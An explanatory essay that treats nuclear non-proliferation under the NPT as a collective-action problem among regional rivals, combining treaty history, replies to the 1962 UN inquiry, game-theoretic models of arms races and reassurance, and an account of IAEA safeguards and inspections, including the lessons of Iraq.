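# Nuclear restraint as a collective-action problem among regional rivals

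## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. One common defence of the treaty is that it keeps regional rivals from building weapons out of fear of each other. On this view, many governments do not want the bomb for its own sake, but would feel compelled to build one if a rival did. Each could safely go without if the other did too, but neither can tell whether the other is secretly building one, and suspicion alone might push both to build. A treaty with inspections gives each government grounds for believing that its rival is abstaining, so both can abstain. Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a collective-action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party leave all of them worse off than they could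 be.

Suppose two countries have a disputed border, a few research reactors each and no bomb. If only one acquired nuclear weapons, it could press its claim and expect the other to give way. If both acquired them, the border would stay where it is, both governments would have less money, and a skirmish between patrols could escalate until a city was destroyed. Both governments therefore prefer a region with no bombs to a region with two arsenals. Then one government sees a large new building across the border in a satellite photograph. The building may be a plant for making reactor fuel or the start of a weapons programme. A cautious government that cannot find out which will start its own weapons programme, the neighbour will notice and do the same, and the region will end up with two arsenals. If international inspectors can enter the building and report what is in it, the first government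 can hold off on starting a weapons programme.

### What states promise under the NPT

Diplomats negotiated the treaty mainly in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen nations. Shaker (1980), a member of Egypt's delegation to those talks, writes in the history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that it opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to Pastinen's *Nuclear Proliferation and the NPT*.

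The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Lottaz and Iwama count 191 signatories in *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*. Four countries outside the treaty have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea joined and later renounced it.

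The two classes make different promises. Under Article I, as the United Nations summarised the draft in 1967, nuclear-weapon states undertake not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage other states to make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons. Under Article III, they also accept safeguards, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts, monitoring and inspections to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these safeguards. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline.

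Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A government that signs therefore gives up the bomb only for as long as it judges the bargain safe, and a neighbour's bomb is the most obvious thing that could change its mind.

### Sagan's version

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) states the argument briefly. A state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region. But it thinks building an arsenal is unlikely to achieve this, presumably because its neighbours would build their own. So it is willing to hold back "if, and only if, its neighbors remain non-nuclear". The NPT makes each state more confident that the others will hold back too, or at least gives it enough warning if a neighbour is about to break out of the treaty.

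Confidence that the neighbour won't build and warning if it does are separate benefits. Warning matters even to a government that half expects the neighbour to cheat, because it can still wait if it would learn of the cheating in time to catch up. Much also depends on whether each rival wants to be the region's only nuclear power. A state that wanted this, and thought it could build in secret and stay ahead, would have a reason to break the bargain even if its neighbour kept it. Whether rivals really prefer being the only nuclear power to mutual restraint determines which kind of game they are playing.

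The passage comes from Sagan's description of somebody else's view, which Sagan calls the "security model". It holds that states build nuclear weapons to meet foreign military threats, above all nuclear ones, and abstain when they face none. The model comes from neorealism, which holds that states have no higher authority to protect them and must look after themselves. In this model, when a rival acquires the bomb, a strong state builds its own and a weak one looks for an ally that already has it. Neorealists can describe the whole history of nuclear weapons as a chain of such responses: the American bomb prompted the Soviet one, which prompted the British and French ones, China armed itself against the United States and later the Soviet Union, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India.

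This origin makes the argument hard to use in the treaty's defence, because the theory that explains why the treaty reassures neighbours also implies that the reassurance eventually wears out. On the security model, as Sagan describes it, American efforts can slow the spread of nuclear weapons but cannot stop it. American promises to defend allies would lose credibility after the Cold War, and every new nuclear state would give its neighbours another reason to follow. Promises by nuclear powers not to attack non-nuclear states would help only for a while, because rivals never stop suspecting each other.

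Sagan then criticises the model because its supporters rely heavily on what leaders said about their own motives, and leaders have good reason to claim that they acted for national security. Supporters also rely on timing. They start from a decision to build weapons and look back for the threat that must have caused it, or from a decision to abstain and look for the threat that must have faded, a method that can explain almost anything. Sagan then offers domestic politics and international norms as rival explanations.

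Later scholars have kept the idea of conditional restraint and changed its details. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, also describes the spread of nuclear weapons as many contests between pairs of local rivals, but argues that the treaty alone persuaded only the states that had little to lose from restraint. Others also wanted something from a superpower, such as a security guarantee (a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them), and the rest stayed out. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, looks beyond local rivals. For Kaplow, each member of an arms control treaty needs a certain level of compliance from the others before its own compliance is worthwhile, and it revises its estimate of their compliance depending on whether violations are discovered. A secret programme in North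 Korea could then weaken restraint in South America, whereas it should hardly matter there if states watch only their neighbours, as in Sagan's passage. Kaplow also allows for an intermediate case, in which some states' conduct counts for more than others'.

### The Irish resolutions and the inquiry of 1962

Parts of the argument are older than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. Shaker traces the idea through further resolutions in 1959 and 1960 to resolution 1665, which the General Assembly adopted unanimously on 4 December 1961. It called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or share the knowledge needed to make them, and states without them would not make them or acquire control of them. Articles I and II of the NPT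 divide the obligations in the same way.

In the late 1950s, though, experts were thinking mainly of actual and proposed American transfers of nuclear weapons to West Germany and other NATO members under shared control, according to the lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2021). That worry had little to do with pairs of regional rivals. The notes separate two concerns that drove the later negotiations: preventing "catalytic" wars, in which a smaller power's actions draw in the great powers, and ending nuclear competitions. Only the second concern resembles Sagan's argument.

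Sweden's proposal was more relevant. Its delegate had suggested to a committee of the UN General Assembly that states without nuclear weapons might form a "non-nuclear club". This led to resolution 1664, *Question of disarmament* (1961), which the Assembly adopted on the same day as the Irish text, by 58 votes to 10 according to a member of the UK Parliament (1962). Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to ask governments on what conditions they would promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and not to accept another country's on their territory.

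If Sagan's passage describes how governments think, many of them should have told the UN inquiry that they would renounce nuclear weapons if their neighbours did. The UN Disarmament Commission's *Addendum 2 to the Report of the Acting Secretary-General on the Inquiry* (1962) contains 44 governments' replies, and only a minority said this. Chile said it most plainly, offering to renounce nuclear weapons if the other Latin American countries made an equivalent commitment. Burma wanted the same promise from every country that was not yet a nuclear power. Poland's one important condition was reciprocity, "particularly between the States whose mutual attitude is essential for their security", by which it chiefly meant West Germany. Czechoslovakia also named West Germany. If the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing, Sweden would join a nuclear-free zone of non-nuclear states in Central and Northern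 Europe, for an initial term of perhaps five years and with some form of mutual control.

Israel came closest to making the full argument. Its government held that arrangements in tense regions had to rest on complete reciprocity, with binding commitments among all the states concerned and mutual inspection. Israel never signed the NPT. A government can sincerely believe that its restraint depends on its neighbours' and still conclude that the treaty on offer does not meet that condition.

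Australia reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Without naming China, its government pointed to a large and ambitious military power in East Asia that had announced it aimed to make nuclear weapons. Australia doubted that regional agreements would work and refused to make any commitment that did not cover all militarily significant states and include adequate verification.

Far more governments, including Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Madagascar, the Philippines and Turkey, tied the promise to general disarmament. A few asked for nothing in return. Cyprus gave a "specific and unconditional undertaking", and Norway saw no need to attach special conditions to a promise not to make or acquire the bomb. India, which would explode a nuclear device twelve years later, said it was willing to enter into any general agreement or specific undertaking on the matter and did not mention China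 or Pakistan.

The inquiry is still imprecise evidence, because governments had to give one answer to two questions. For NATO members, the question about foreign weapons on their soil was the harder one. Edward Heath told the UK Parliament (1961) that Britain had voted against the Swedish resolution because NATO's strategy relied on deploying American-controlled warheads in Europe. The Dutch and American governments also distinguished between the two questions in their replies. Some governments that called for general disarmament may have objected only to the part about foreign weapons. Calling for general disarmament also committed them to nothing, since nobody expected it soon.

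Sweden was more candid a year later, in 1963. Verdier recounts that Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the United States that Sweden could develop its own nuclear weapons quickly and easily. Erlander added that Sweden had no desire to do so, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that a great-power agreement to end tests and halt the spread of nuclear weapons would "spare the Government from facing this issue".

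Here a leader with a real nuclear option tied his country's decision to West Germany's. Verdier takes the remark as evidence that Sweden's restraint and the NPT went together. The remark does not fully fit Sagan's wording, because Sweden was not abstaining only if all its neighbours remained non-nuclear. The Soviet Union, a far more threatening power across the Baltic, had had the bomb since 1949. Erlander feared a new nuclear state in the region. He also had an American audience. The United States had more influence over West Germany's nuclear future than any other country, and Erlander had an obvious interest in making Swedish restraint sound as if it depended on how the Americans used that influence.

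### The charge of inequality

Governments were complaining about unequal rules before the treaty existed. In 1962 replies to the UN Disarmament Commission, Greece objected that nuclear weapons should not be the privilege of certain countries when the UN Charter made all members equal. Panama saw no reason to limit its own sovereignty for the benefit of countries that had the bomb. The Congo was willing to help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons but rejected the idea that members of the "nuclear club" were entitled to keep making them.

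One early answer was that only some countries could be trusted with the bomb. Robert Menzies, the prime minister of Australia, argued in 1957 that the world was better off if only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. He said these powers understood the weapons well enough to fear using them, and that irresponsible action would become more likely if more countries made them. This argument was unlikely to persuade Greece or Panama, because it required them to accept that they were among the irresponsible countries.

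The argument from neighbours is a more tactful reply. Under the treaty, a non-nuclear-weapon state gives up a weapon that five other powers keep, but its neighbour gives up the same weapon on the same terms. If that neighbour is the rival it fears, the state has made a good bargain, even though the treaty favours the five.

George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, stated the premise of this reply in December 1984: "Proliferation begets proliferation." Sagan quotes the line as a neat summary of the security model. One state's bomb may well drive its neighbour to build one too. To conclude that the neighbour should accept an unequal treaty, however, a defender of the treaty must also show that the neighbour's main worry is other non-nuclear states.

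The argument also suits the nuclear-weapon states, because if restraint depends on neighbours, the failure of the five to disarm should make little difference to it. Sagan spells this out as an implication of the security model, under which the promises in Article VI are "merely sops to public opinion". Keeping or breaking them would not much affect what non-nuclear states do, because it would not change their security. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never delivered the promised disarmament and that members have quarrelled over it at every review conference, the meeting held every five years to assess the treaty. Those quarrels do not refute the model, since a state can object to the lack of disarmament without starting a weapons programme.

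The 1962 replies are more direct evidence against the argument. Nigeria thought promises by small nations were futile without at least partial disarmament by the two superpowers, and the Congo said that countries without nuclear weapons would bind themselves only as a result of progress in disarmament. Yet of the 44 governments whose replies are in the document, all but India and Israel eventually joined the NPT, even though it came without general disarmament. Either they had never been serious about the condition, or something else in the treaty or alongside it made up for the lack of disarmament.

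### What has to be true

The argument can explain why a state has abstained from nuclear weapons only if that state is ready to build them if its rival does and content to abstain if its rival abstains. If their stated positions are sincere, Cyprus and Norway would have abstained anyway, so reassurance doesn't explain their restraint. Nor does the argument apply to a government that wants the bomb for prestige or conquest, because it would build one even if its rival abstained.

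The danger must also come from a local rival that does not yet have nuclear weapons. Many governments in 1962 had other fears. New Zealand said it relied on nuclear-armed allies to defend it against other nuclear powers, and the Netherlands was worried about the Soviet Union. A non-nuclear neighbour's promise to remain non-nuclear could not have removed either concern.

Warning has to be reliable. Article X requires three months' notice only from a state that leaves openly, so warning of cheating must come from inspectors or spies. It must also come early. In 1996 Sagan cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme.

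Finally, early warning of a neighbour's bomb makes a state safer only if the state can act on it. A state with reactors, engineers and money can start its own programme. One without them needs an ally willing to risk nuclear retaliation on its behalf.

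## Is the choice between two rivals a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

When two rivals each decide whether to build nuclear weapons, each government faces four possible outcomes: neither state builds them, both do, only it does, or only its rival does. Whether it should hold back when its rival does depends on how it ranks these outcomes. Game theorists write this ranking as a table of payoffs.

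Suppose each state's payoff is 0 if neither builds the bomb. Building it lowers a state's payoff by *c*, which covers the expense and the diplomatic trouble. A state that arms alone gains *g* from its lead, so its payoff is *g* − *c*, while its unarmed rival loses *l*. If both build, neither has a lead and each gets −*c*. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the same table applies to its rival.

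| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0 | −*l* |
| **State builds** | *g* − *c* | −*c* |

The state's best choice depends on two comparisons. If its rival shows restraint, building is better when *g* is greater than *c*. If its rival builds, building is better when *l* is greater than *c*. Each condition can be true or false, which gives four different games. The numbers below are illustrative, with *c* fixed at 3.

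| Game | *g* | *l* | Build alone | Neither builds | Both build | Only one unarmed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −10 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| Assurance game | 1 | 10 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| Chicken | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| No wish to build | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −2 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

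In the prisoner's dilemma, both states build and get −3, although both could have had 0. In the assurance game, they may both get either 0 or −3, depending on what each expects the other to do. The last row fits Cyprus and Norway, if they were sincere in 1962.

Reassuring a rival promotes restraint only in the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by building even if it learns that its rival will abstain. In chicken, reassurance makes restraint less likely, because a government that expects its rival to abstain has a reason to build. Each side instead tries to convince the other that it will build no matter what, so that the other backs down.

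The choice is an assurance game only if the cost of a bomb, *c*, is greater than the gain from getting ahead, *g*, and less than the loss from falling behind, *l*. If the gain and the loss are equal, no cost can lie between them, so an assurance game cannot arise. Verdier, for example, sets them equal and treats local rivalries as prisoner's dilemmas.

Unequal stakes are plausible when both governments are content with what they have. A state that is happy with its border would lose a great deal if an armed neighbour moved it, and would gain little by moving it the other way. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives reasons why a government might not want more land: the land may lack raw materials, cost too much to garrison, or contain people the state could not easily absorb. But if one government wants the border moved badly enough to build nuclear weapons alone, it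 will build them regardless of what its neighbour does, and the neighbour's best reply is to build them too.

The table also subtracts the same *c* from the payoff of a state that builds, whether or not its rival builds. This omits the danger of nuclear war that two hostile arsenals could bring and a single arsenal does not. If that danger lowered each state's payoff by a further 8, the payoff from mutual building would be −11. That is worse than being the only unarmed state, so the prisoner's dilemma in the table would become a game of chicken.

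### The game in Sagan's passage

Sagan writes that each state would prefer to be the only nuclear power in its region, which means that *g* is greater than *c*. If each would also build a bomb in response to its neighbour's, *l* is greater than *c* too. These two conditions make the choice a prisoner's dilemma. If the two governments choose once, and neither sees the other's choice first, both build, because each would build even if it were certain of its neighbour's restraint.

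A government would still hold back if it expected its neighbour to build its own bomb in response at once, because the gain *g* would then vanish and building would yield −3 instead of 2.

However, the bargain works only if both states can respond to each other and neither ever gets the last move. Suppose one state chooses first and the other makes the final choice after seeing what the first did. With these payoffs, the second state would build a bomb if the first did, but it would also build one if the first showed restraint, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. The first state can foresee this, so it builds.

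In practice, matching takes time. Suppose a short-lived lead is worth 1 instead of 5, and a state that catches up late loses 1 in the meantime, on top of the 3 it spends on its own bomb. A state's payoff is then 0 if both wait, −2 if it builds first, −3 if both build at the same time, and −4 if it catches up late. These payoffs have the same order as in the assurance game. So Sagan's account can work like an assurance game if the neighbour sees the programme and matches it before the lead is worth much. Inspections matter because they could reveal a secret programme sooner.

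We cannot tell from a government's own statements which game it is in. Chile's conditional offer of 1962 fits an assurance game, but a state in a prisoner's dilemma would sign the same promise, because it also prefers a region with no bombs to a region full of them. It would then have a reason to cheat.

### How much trust restraint requires

Even in an assurance game, a government has to choose without being sure what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. Its expected payoffs are:

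- if it restrains itself: −(1 − *p*)*l*
- if it builds: *p*(*g* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *pg* − *c*

Restraint is at least as good as building when −(1 − *p*)*l* ≥ *pg* − *c*. Provided that *l* is greater than *g*, this rearranges to

*p* ≥ *p\** = (*l* − *c*) / (*l* − *g*).

The trust threshold, *p\**, is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a state's own restraint is its best choice. In the assurance game above, it is (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9, or about 78%. A government that is 75% sure its neighbour will abstain should therefore build, even though it would much rather live in a region with no bombs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same formula gives 7/5, which is greater than 1, so no amount of trust is enough to make restraint the best choice.

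The threshold depends heavily on how much a state stands to lose. If *l* rises from 10 to 100, because a state fears for its existence rather than a border province, the threshold rises to 98%. A more expensive bomb lowers the threshold, to 44% if *c* doubles to 6 with *l* at 10 and *g* unchanged, because a government must be more suspicious of its rival before it will spend that much on protection.

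Two peaceful states can both build nuclear weapons, because each one's restraint depends on what it expects the other to do as well as on what it wants. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model this with two types of player. A "normal" player has the preferences of an assurance game, and a "bad" player always arms. When the two sides choose at the same time, restraint is possible only if neither side thinks the probability that the other is bad exceeds a certain limit, which is 2/9 with the payoffs used here.

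Restraint is possible only if both sides are under the limit, so it is not enough for one of them to be known to be peaceful. Suppose everyone knows that state A is peaceful, while state B has a one-in-four chance of being bad. A builds out of fear. Even if B is peaceful, it knows that A is afraid and will build, so it builds too. Even when both sides are under the limit, they may still both arm, since a state that expects its neighbour to build does best by building.

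Letting one side move first can reduce the trust that restraint requires. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version with turns, a normal player that moves second copies what it sees. Building first then gains nothing, because the other side always builds too, and *g* drops out of the calculation. The state that moves first loses 10 if it restrains itself and the other turns out to be bad, and it loses 3 for certain if it builds. It therefore needs to be only 70% sure that the other is normal, instead of 78%. But if the second state mistakes restraint for building one time in ten and acts on the mistake, the required trust returns to 78%.

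### Why states that want peace frighten each other

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, a name Jervis took from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a poorer but certain meal and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one might still leave because he thinks another has misunderstood the plan, will be unable to resist a rabbit, or distrusts somebody else in the group. Voicing such a doubt makes things worse, because it gives the others a new reason to leave.

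States face difficulties that the hunters do not. A government cannot bind its successors, so even a sincere promise may lapse when a new leader takes power. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also make others less safe, a problem that Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. The new building in the satellite photograph poses the same problem if its government wants a bomb only to deter invasion, because the neighbour would face that bomb whatever the motive.

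Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum whose author reasoned this way about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, each would have spent a good deal of money and the advantages would cancel out. The author concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither side might build, which is the top left cell of the table, and this omission made the case for the railway look much stronger than it was.

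Jervis thinks the fear of being the only one to hold back contributes most to the dilemma. That fear corresponds to *l* in the table. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. The central question in the American argument over the hydrogen bomb was whether the United States was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme thought it had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union take a temporary lead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The two camps could have fully agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme.

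Leaders also misjudge how they look to others. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. On that view, any Soviet objection was a sign of guilt. A state that reasons like this will take its neighbour's alarm as proof of hostility and arm further. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. British governments in the 1930s understood that arms can frighten a peaceful state, and Jervis argues that this helped lead them to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

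### How a small fear spreads

If both governments know that they are in a stag hunt, it is hard to see why they would not agree to forgo weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) raise this objection in *Arms Races and Negotiations* and offer an answer. Their payoffs are the same as in the table above, except that each government knows its own cost of arming and only the range of costs that its rival might have. The cost is low for a leader who enjoys the prestige of a nuclear arsenal or can buy fissile material cheaply, and high for one who would rather spend the money on fighting poverty.

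A government whose cost is below *g* will always arm. Even if such governments are rare, one whose cost is slightly above *g* will arm too, because it only slightly prefers mutual restraint and the small risk of facing a rival that always arms is enough to change its choice. That increases the risk for governments with slightly higher costs, so they also arm, and so on up the scale.

The process runs quickly in this illustrative example. If *l* is 10, *g* is 0.4, and every cost between 0 and 8 is equally likely, only 5% of possible governments are committed to arming at the start. A government that faces a 5% chance of an armed rival will arm if its cost is below 0.88, which raises the share to 11%. Repeating the calculation gives 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and 100%. Every government arms, although 95% would have preferred a region with no weapons and each knew that its rival very probably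 did too.

The result depends on how costs are distributed among governments. Fear keeps spreading if there is always another government close enough to arming that a slightly higher risk tips it over. If 5% of governments are committed to arming and all the others have costs between 6 and 8, a 5% risk is far too small to move even a government with a cost of 6, so fear does not spread. The spiral also fails to start if everybody knows one government's preferences and committed armers are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström therefore show that a small chance of meeting an aggressor can be enough to cause an arms race. Whether it was enough for any actual pair of states depends on what each believed about the other's costs, which cannot be determined from the model.

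Talking can stop the spread. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful, and if all governments say the same thing, their messages carry no information. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Baliga and Sjöström count an arms control treaty as cheap talk if no authority can enforce it.

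In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, committed armers and the governments least eager to arm both send a friendly message. Governments in between send a hostile one, because they care most about matching their rival and a hostile message ensures that each side knows what the other will do next. If both messages are hostile, neither government is a committed armer, and neither builds. If one is hostile and the other friendly, both build. Two friendly messages lead to restraint unless one of the senders is a committed armer. Because the governments in between have identified themselves, the peaceful ones no longer need to worry about them, and fear stops spreading from one type of government to the next. If committed armers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

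This picture of diplomacy is odd, since few foreign ministries would expect two threatening speeches to produce disarmament. Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples fit parts of it. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany pause warship building for a year, but Germany took a hard line and the arms race continued. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to comply. These examples show that governments have sent both sincere and insincere friendly messages, but they don't show that talk reveals which are sincere.

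Talk can help in an assurance game because most governments want to know what their rival will do so they can match it. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would arm whatever their rival planned to do. A treaty without inspectors could therefore help rivals who both prefer mutual restraint, but not rivals who would each rather be armed alone.

### Reassurance that costs something

A government can more easily convince a rival that its intentions are peaceful if it does something an aggressor would not. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. In the disputed-border example, the government that owns the suspicious building could stop work on it for a year. If it wanted only electricity, it would lose some electricity,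 but if it wanted a bomb, it would lose a year's head start.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of Kydd's argument. Each state is either benign, with the preferences of an assurance game, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows the other's type. They make a smaller version of the choice first, see what the other did, and then make the main one. Both types lose equally if they hold back and the other does not. If the other does hold back, only the hostile type loses something by doing the same, because it would rather have taken advantage. There should then be a first step of restraint that is large enough to deter a hostile state from taking it but small enough for a benign one to risk.

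The right size for that step depends on how much the rivals already trust each other. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, and a one-in-three chance that the other side is benign, the first round has to matter at least two-thirds as much as the second and less than twice as much. If the chance is one in ten, the first round has to matter between 20% and 25% as much as the second. Below 20%, a hostile state would fake good behaviour in order to cheat later, and above 25%, a benign state would not dare to go first. So a suitable first step exists at any level of trust, as Kydd argues, but very suspicious governments would have to judge its size quite precisely.

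Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, playing for small sums of money. As Kydd's theory implies, a cooperative first move was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the first round mattered more. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the round mattered least and nearly 85% when it mattered most. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had been moderately important.

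But the players cooperated much less than the theory predicted. When the chance of meeting a benign partner was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even when the first round was about the right size. These players knew the payoffs and the odds, and they saw each other's moves without error. Governments have none of those advantages, though they have more time to think and much more at stake. The experiment supports the idea that costly signals reduce mistrust, but it gives little reason to expect them to remove it when trust is low to begin with.

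### When the rivals meet again every year

If both governments would rather be armed alone than have both abstain, neither talk nor signals of good character will help, because neither has good character to signal. Restraint is still possible if they face the same choice repeatedly and each can punish the other. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are yearly, each government could abstain until the other builds, then build for good. A government that keeps this bargain gets 0 every year. One that breaks it gets 2 in the first year and −3 in every year after that.

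Let *δ* be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Breaking the bargain doesn't pay if

*g* − *c* ≤ *δc* / (1 − *δ*), which is the same as *δ* ≥ 1 − *c*/*g*.

With *g* = 5 and *c* = 3, the government must value next year at least 40% as much as this one. A stable government should meet that threshold easily, but a leader who expects to lose power within months might not.

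The bargain depends not only on patience but also, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky note, on how accurately each side can observe the other, since a government cannot punish cheating it doesn't see and may punish cheating that never happened. Such mistakes can do lasting harm even between peaceful rivals. In their repeated version of the assurance game, the players care only about the present round, so threats play no part, and repetition matters only because it lets them learn about each other. If a state can tell when its rival has misread a peaceful act, it can try again, and two normal players eventually settle into peace. If it can't tell, a single misreading may start a conflict that never ends, and the chance of this remains substantial even when misreadings are very rare.

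For the threat of punishment to deter cheating, the betrayed state must also be able to carry it out. The calculation above assumes that a state which discovers cheating can build its own bomb the next year. But a neighbour that was already armed might prevent this by threatening war or bombing the state's reactors. Its lead would then last much longer than a year, and the prospect of retaliation would no longer deter it.

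The two games have opposite implications for latent capability, the civilian nuclear technology that would let a state build a bomb quickly. In an assurance game, a state that closed its enrichment plant would reassure its neighbour and make restraint easier for both. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it would give up its ability to retaliate, which was the neighbour's reason for holding back.

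## What do inspections and early warning change?

Inspections can expose a secret weapons programme in time for a rival to respond, or reassure the rival that there is none. Their value depends on what inspectors can see and what the rival can do in response to what they find.

### From declarations to inspections

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a non-nuclear-weapon state lists its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, it must also send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. In the example of the disputed border, inspectors should therefore have known what the large new building was for before the neighbour photographed it. The agency keeps such plans confidential, so the neighbour would have to trust the inspectors' conclusions. Argentina and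 Brazil reduced their dependence on the agency's inspectors by setting up a joint inspectorate to check each other's plants.

The next step is accounting. A plant operator takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is there. Inspectors check the books and take their own measurements. This is easy with fuel rods, which they can count. Powders and liquids are harder, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes, so the books never balance exactly. If a plant separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear without standing out from the measurement error.

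Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. According to the glossary, an operator could cheat by replacing fuel with dummies, borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there, or falsifying the records. Using several inspection methods at once makes each of these harder, since a camera may record the swap even if the dummy fuel matches the accounts. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's totals for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, more than 24,000 seals checked, nearly 1,400 cameras, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

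Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must notice. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The table gives these quantities and the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. It also gives the agency's traditional timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

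| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

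In the first two rows, the goal is longer than the time a state would need, so a government with plutonium metal in store could finish the parts before inspectors were due to notice the loss. The estimates assume that the state already has the factories and has tested the other components, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, how much warning a neighbour gets depends heavily on what the other side's civilian industry keeps in stock. A country with only low-enriched fuel would need months and a way to enrich it further, while one with a store of separated plutonium might need a week or two.

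### Iraq and the sites it did not declare

Iraq belonged to the NPT throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending heavily on a secret effort to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the same complex the inspectors visited. The world learned how large the effort was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers.

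The inspectors had mostly done what governments asked, which was to check that Iraq's declarations were correct. They made little effort to check that the declarations were complete. The agency could in principle demand a special inspection of a suspicious site, but it had never done so at an undeclared one. A programme that left the declared material alone had almost no chance of being detected.

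Even the material Iraq had declared to inspectors was less secure than it looked. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel, which inspectors were checking only about twice a year. The plan would have directly tested the timeliness goals for detecting diversion, but the war interrupted it. Iraq evidently thought it could act before inspectors detected the diversion.

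In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to sign. A state that signs must also report on its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask, usually with a day's notice, to visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material and take samples there. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, described the change as a move from accounting to "detective work".

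If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and the evidence raises no concern, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can vouch only for the material the state declared. The difference is large for a suspicious neighbour, because Iraq would have passed the narrower test in 1989 despite its secret weapons programme.

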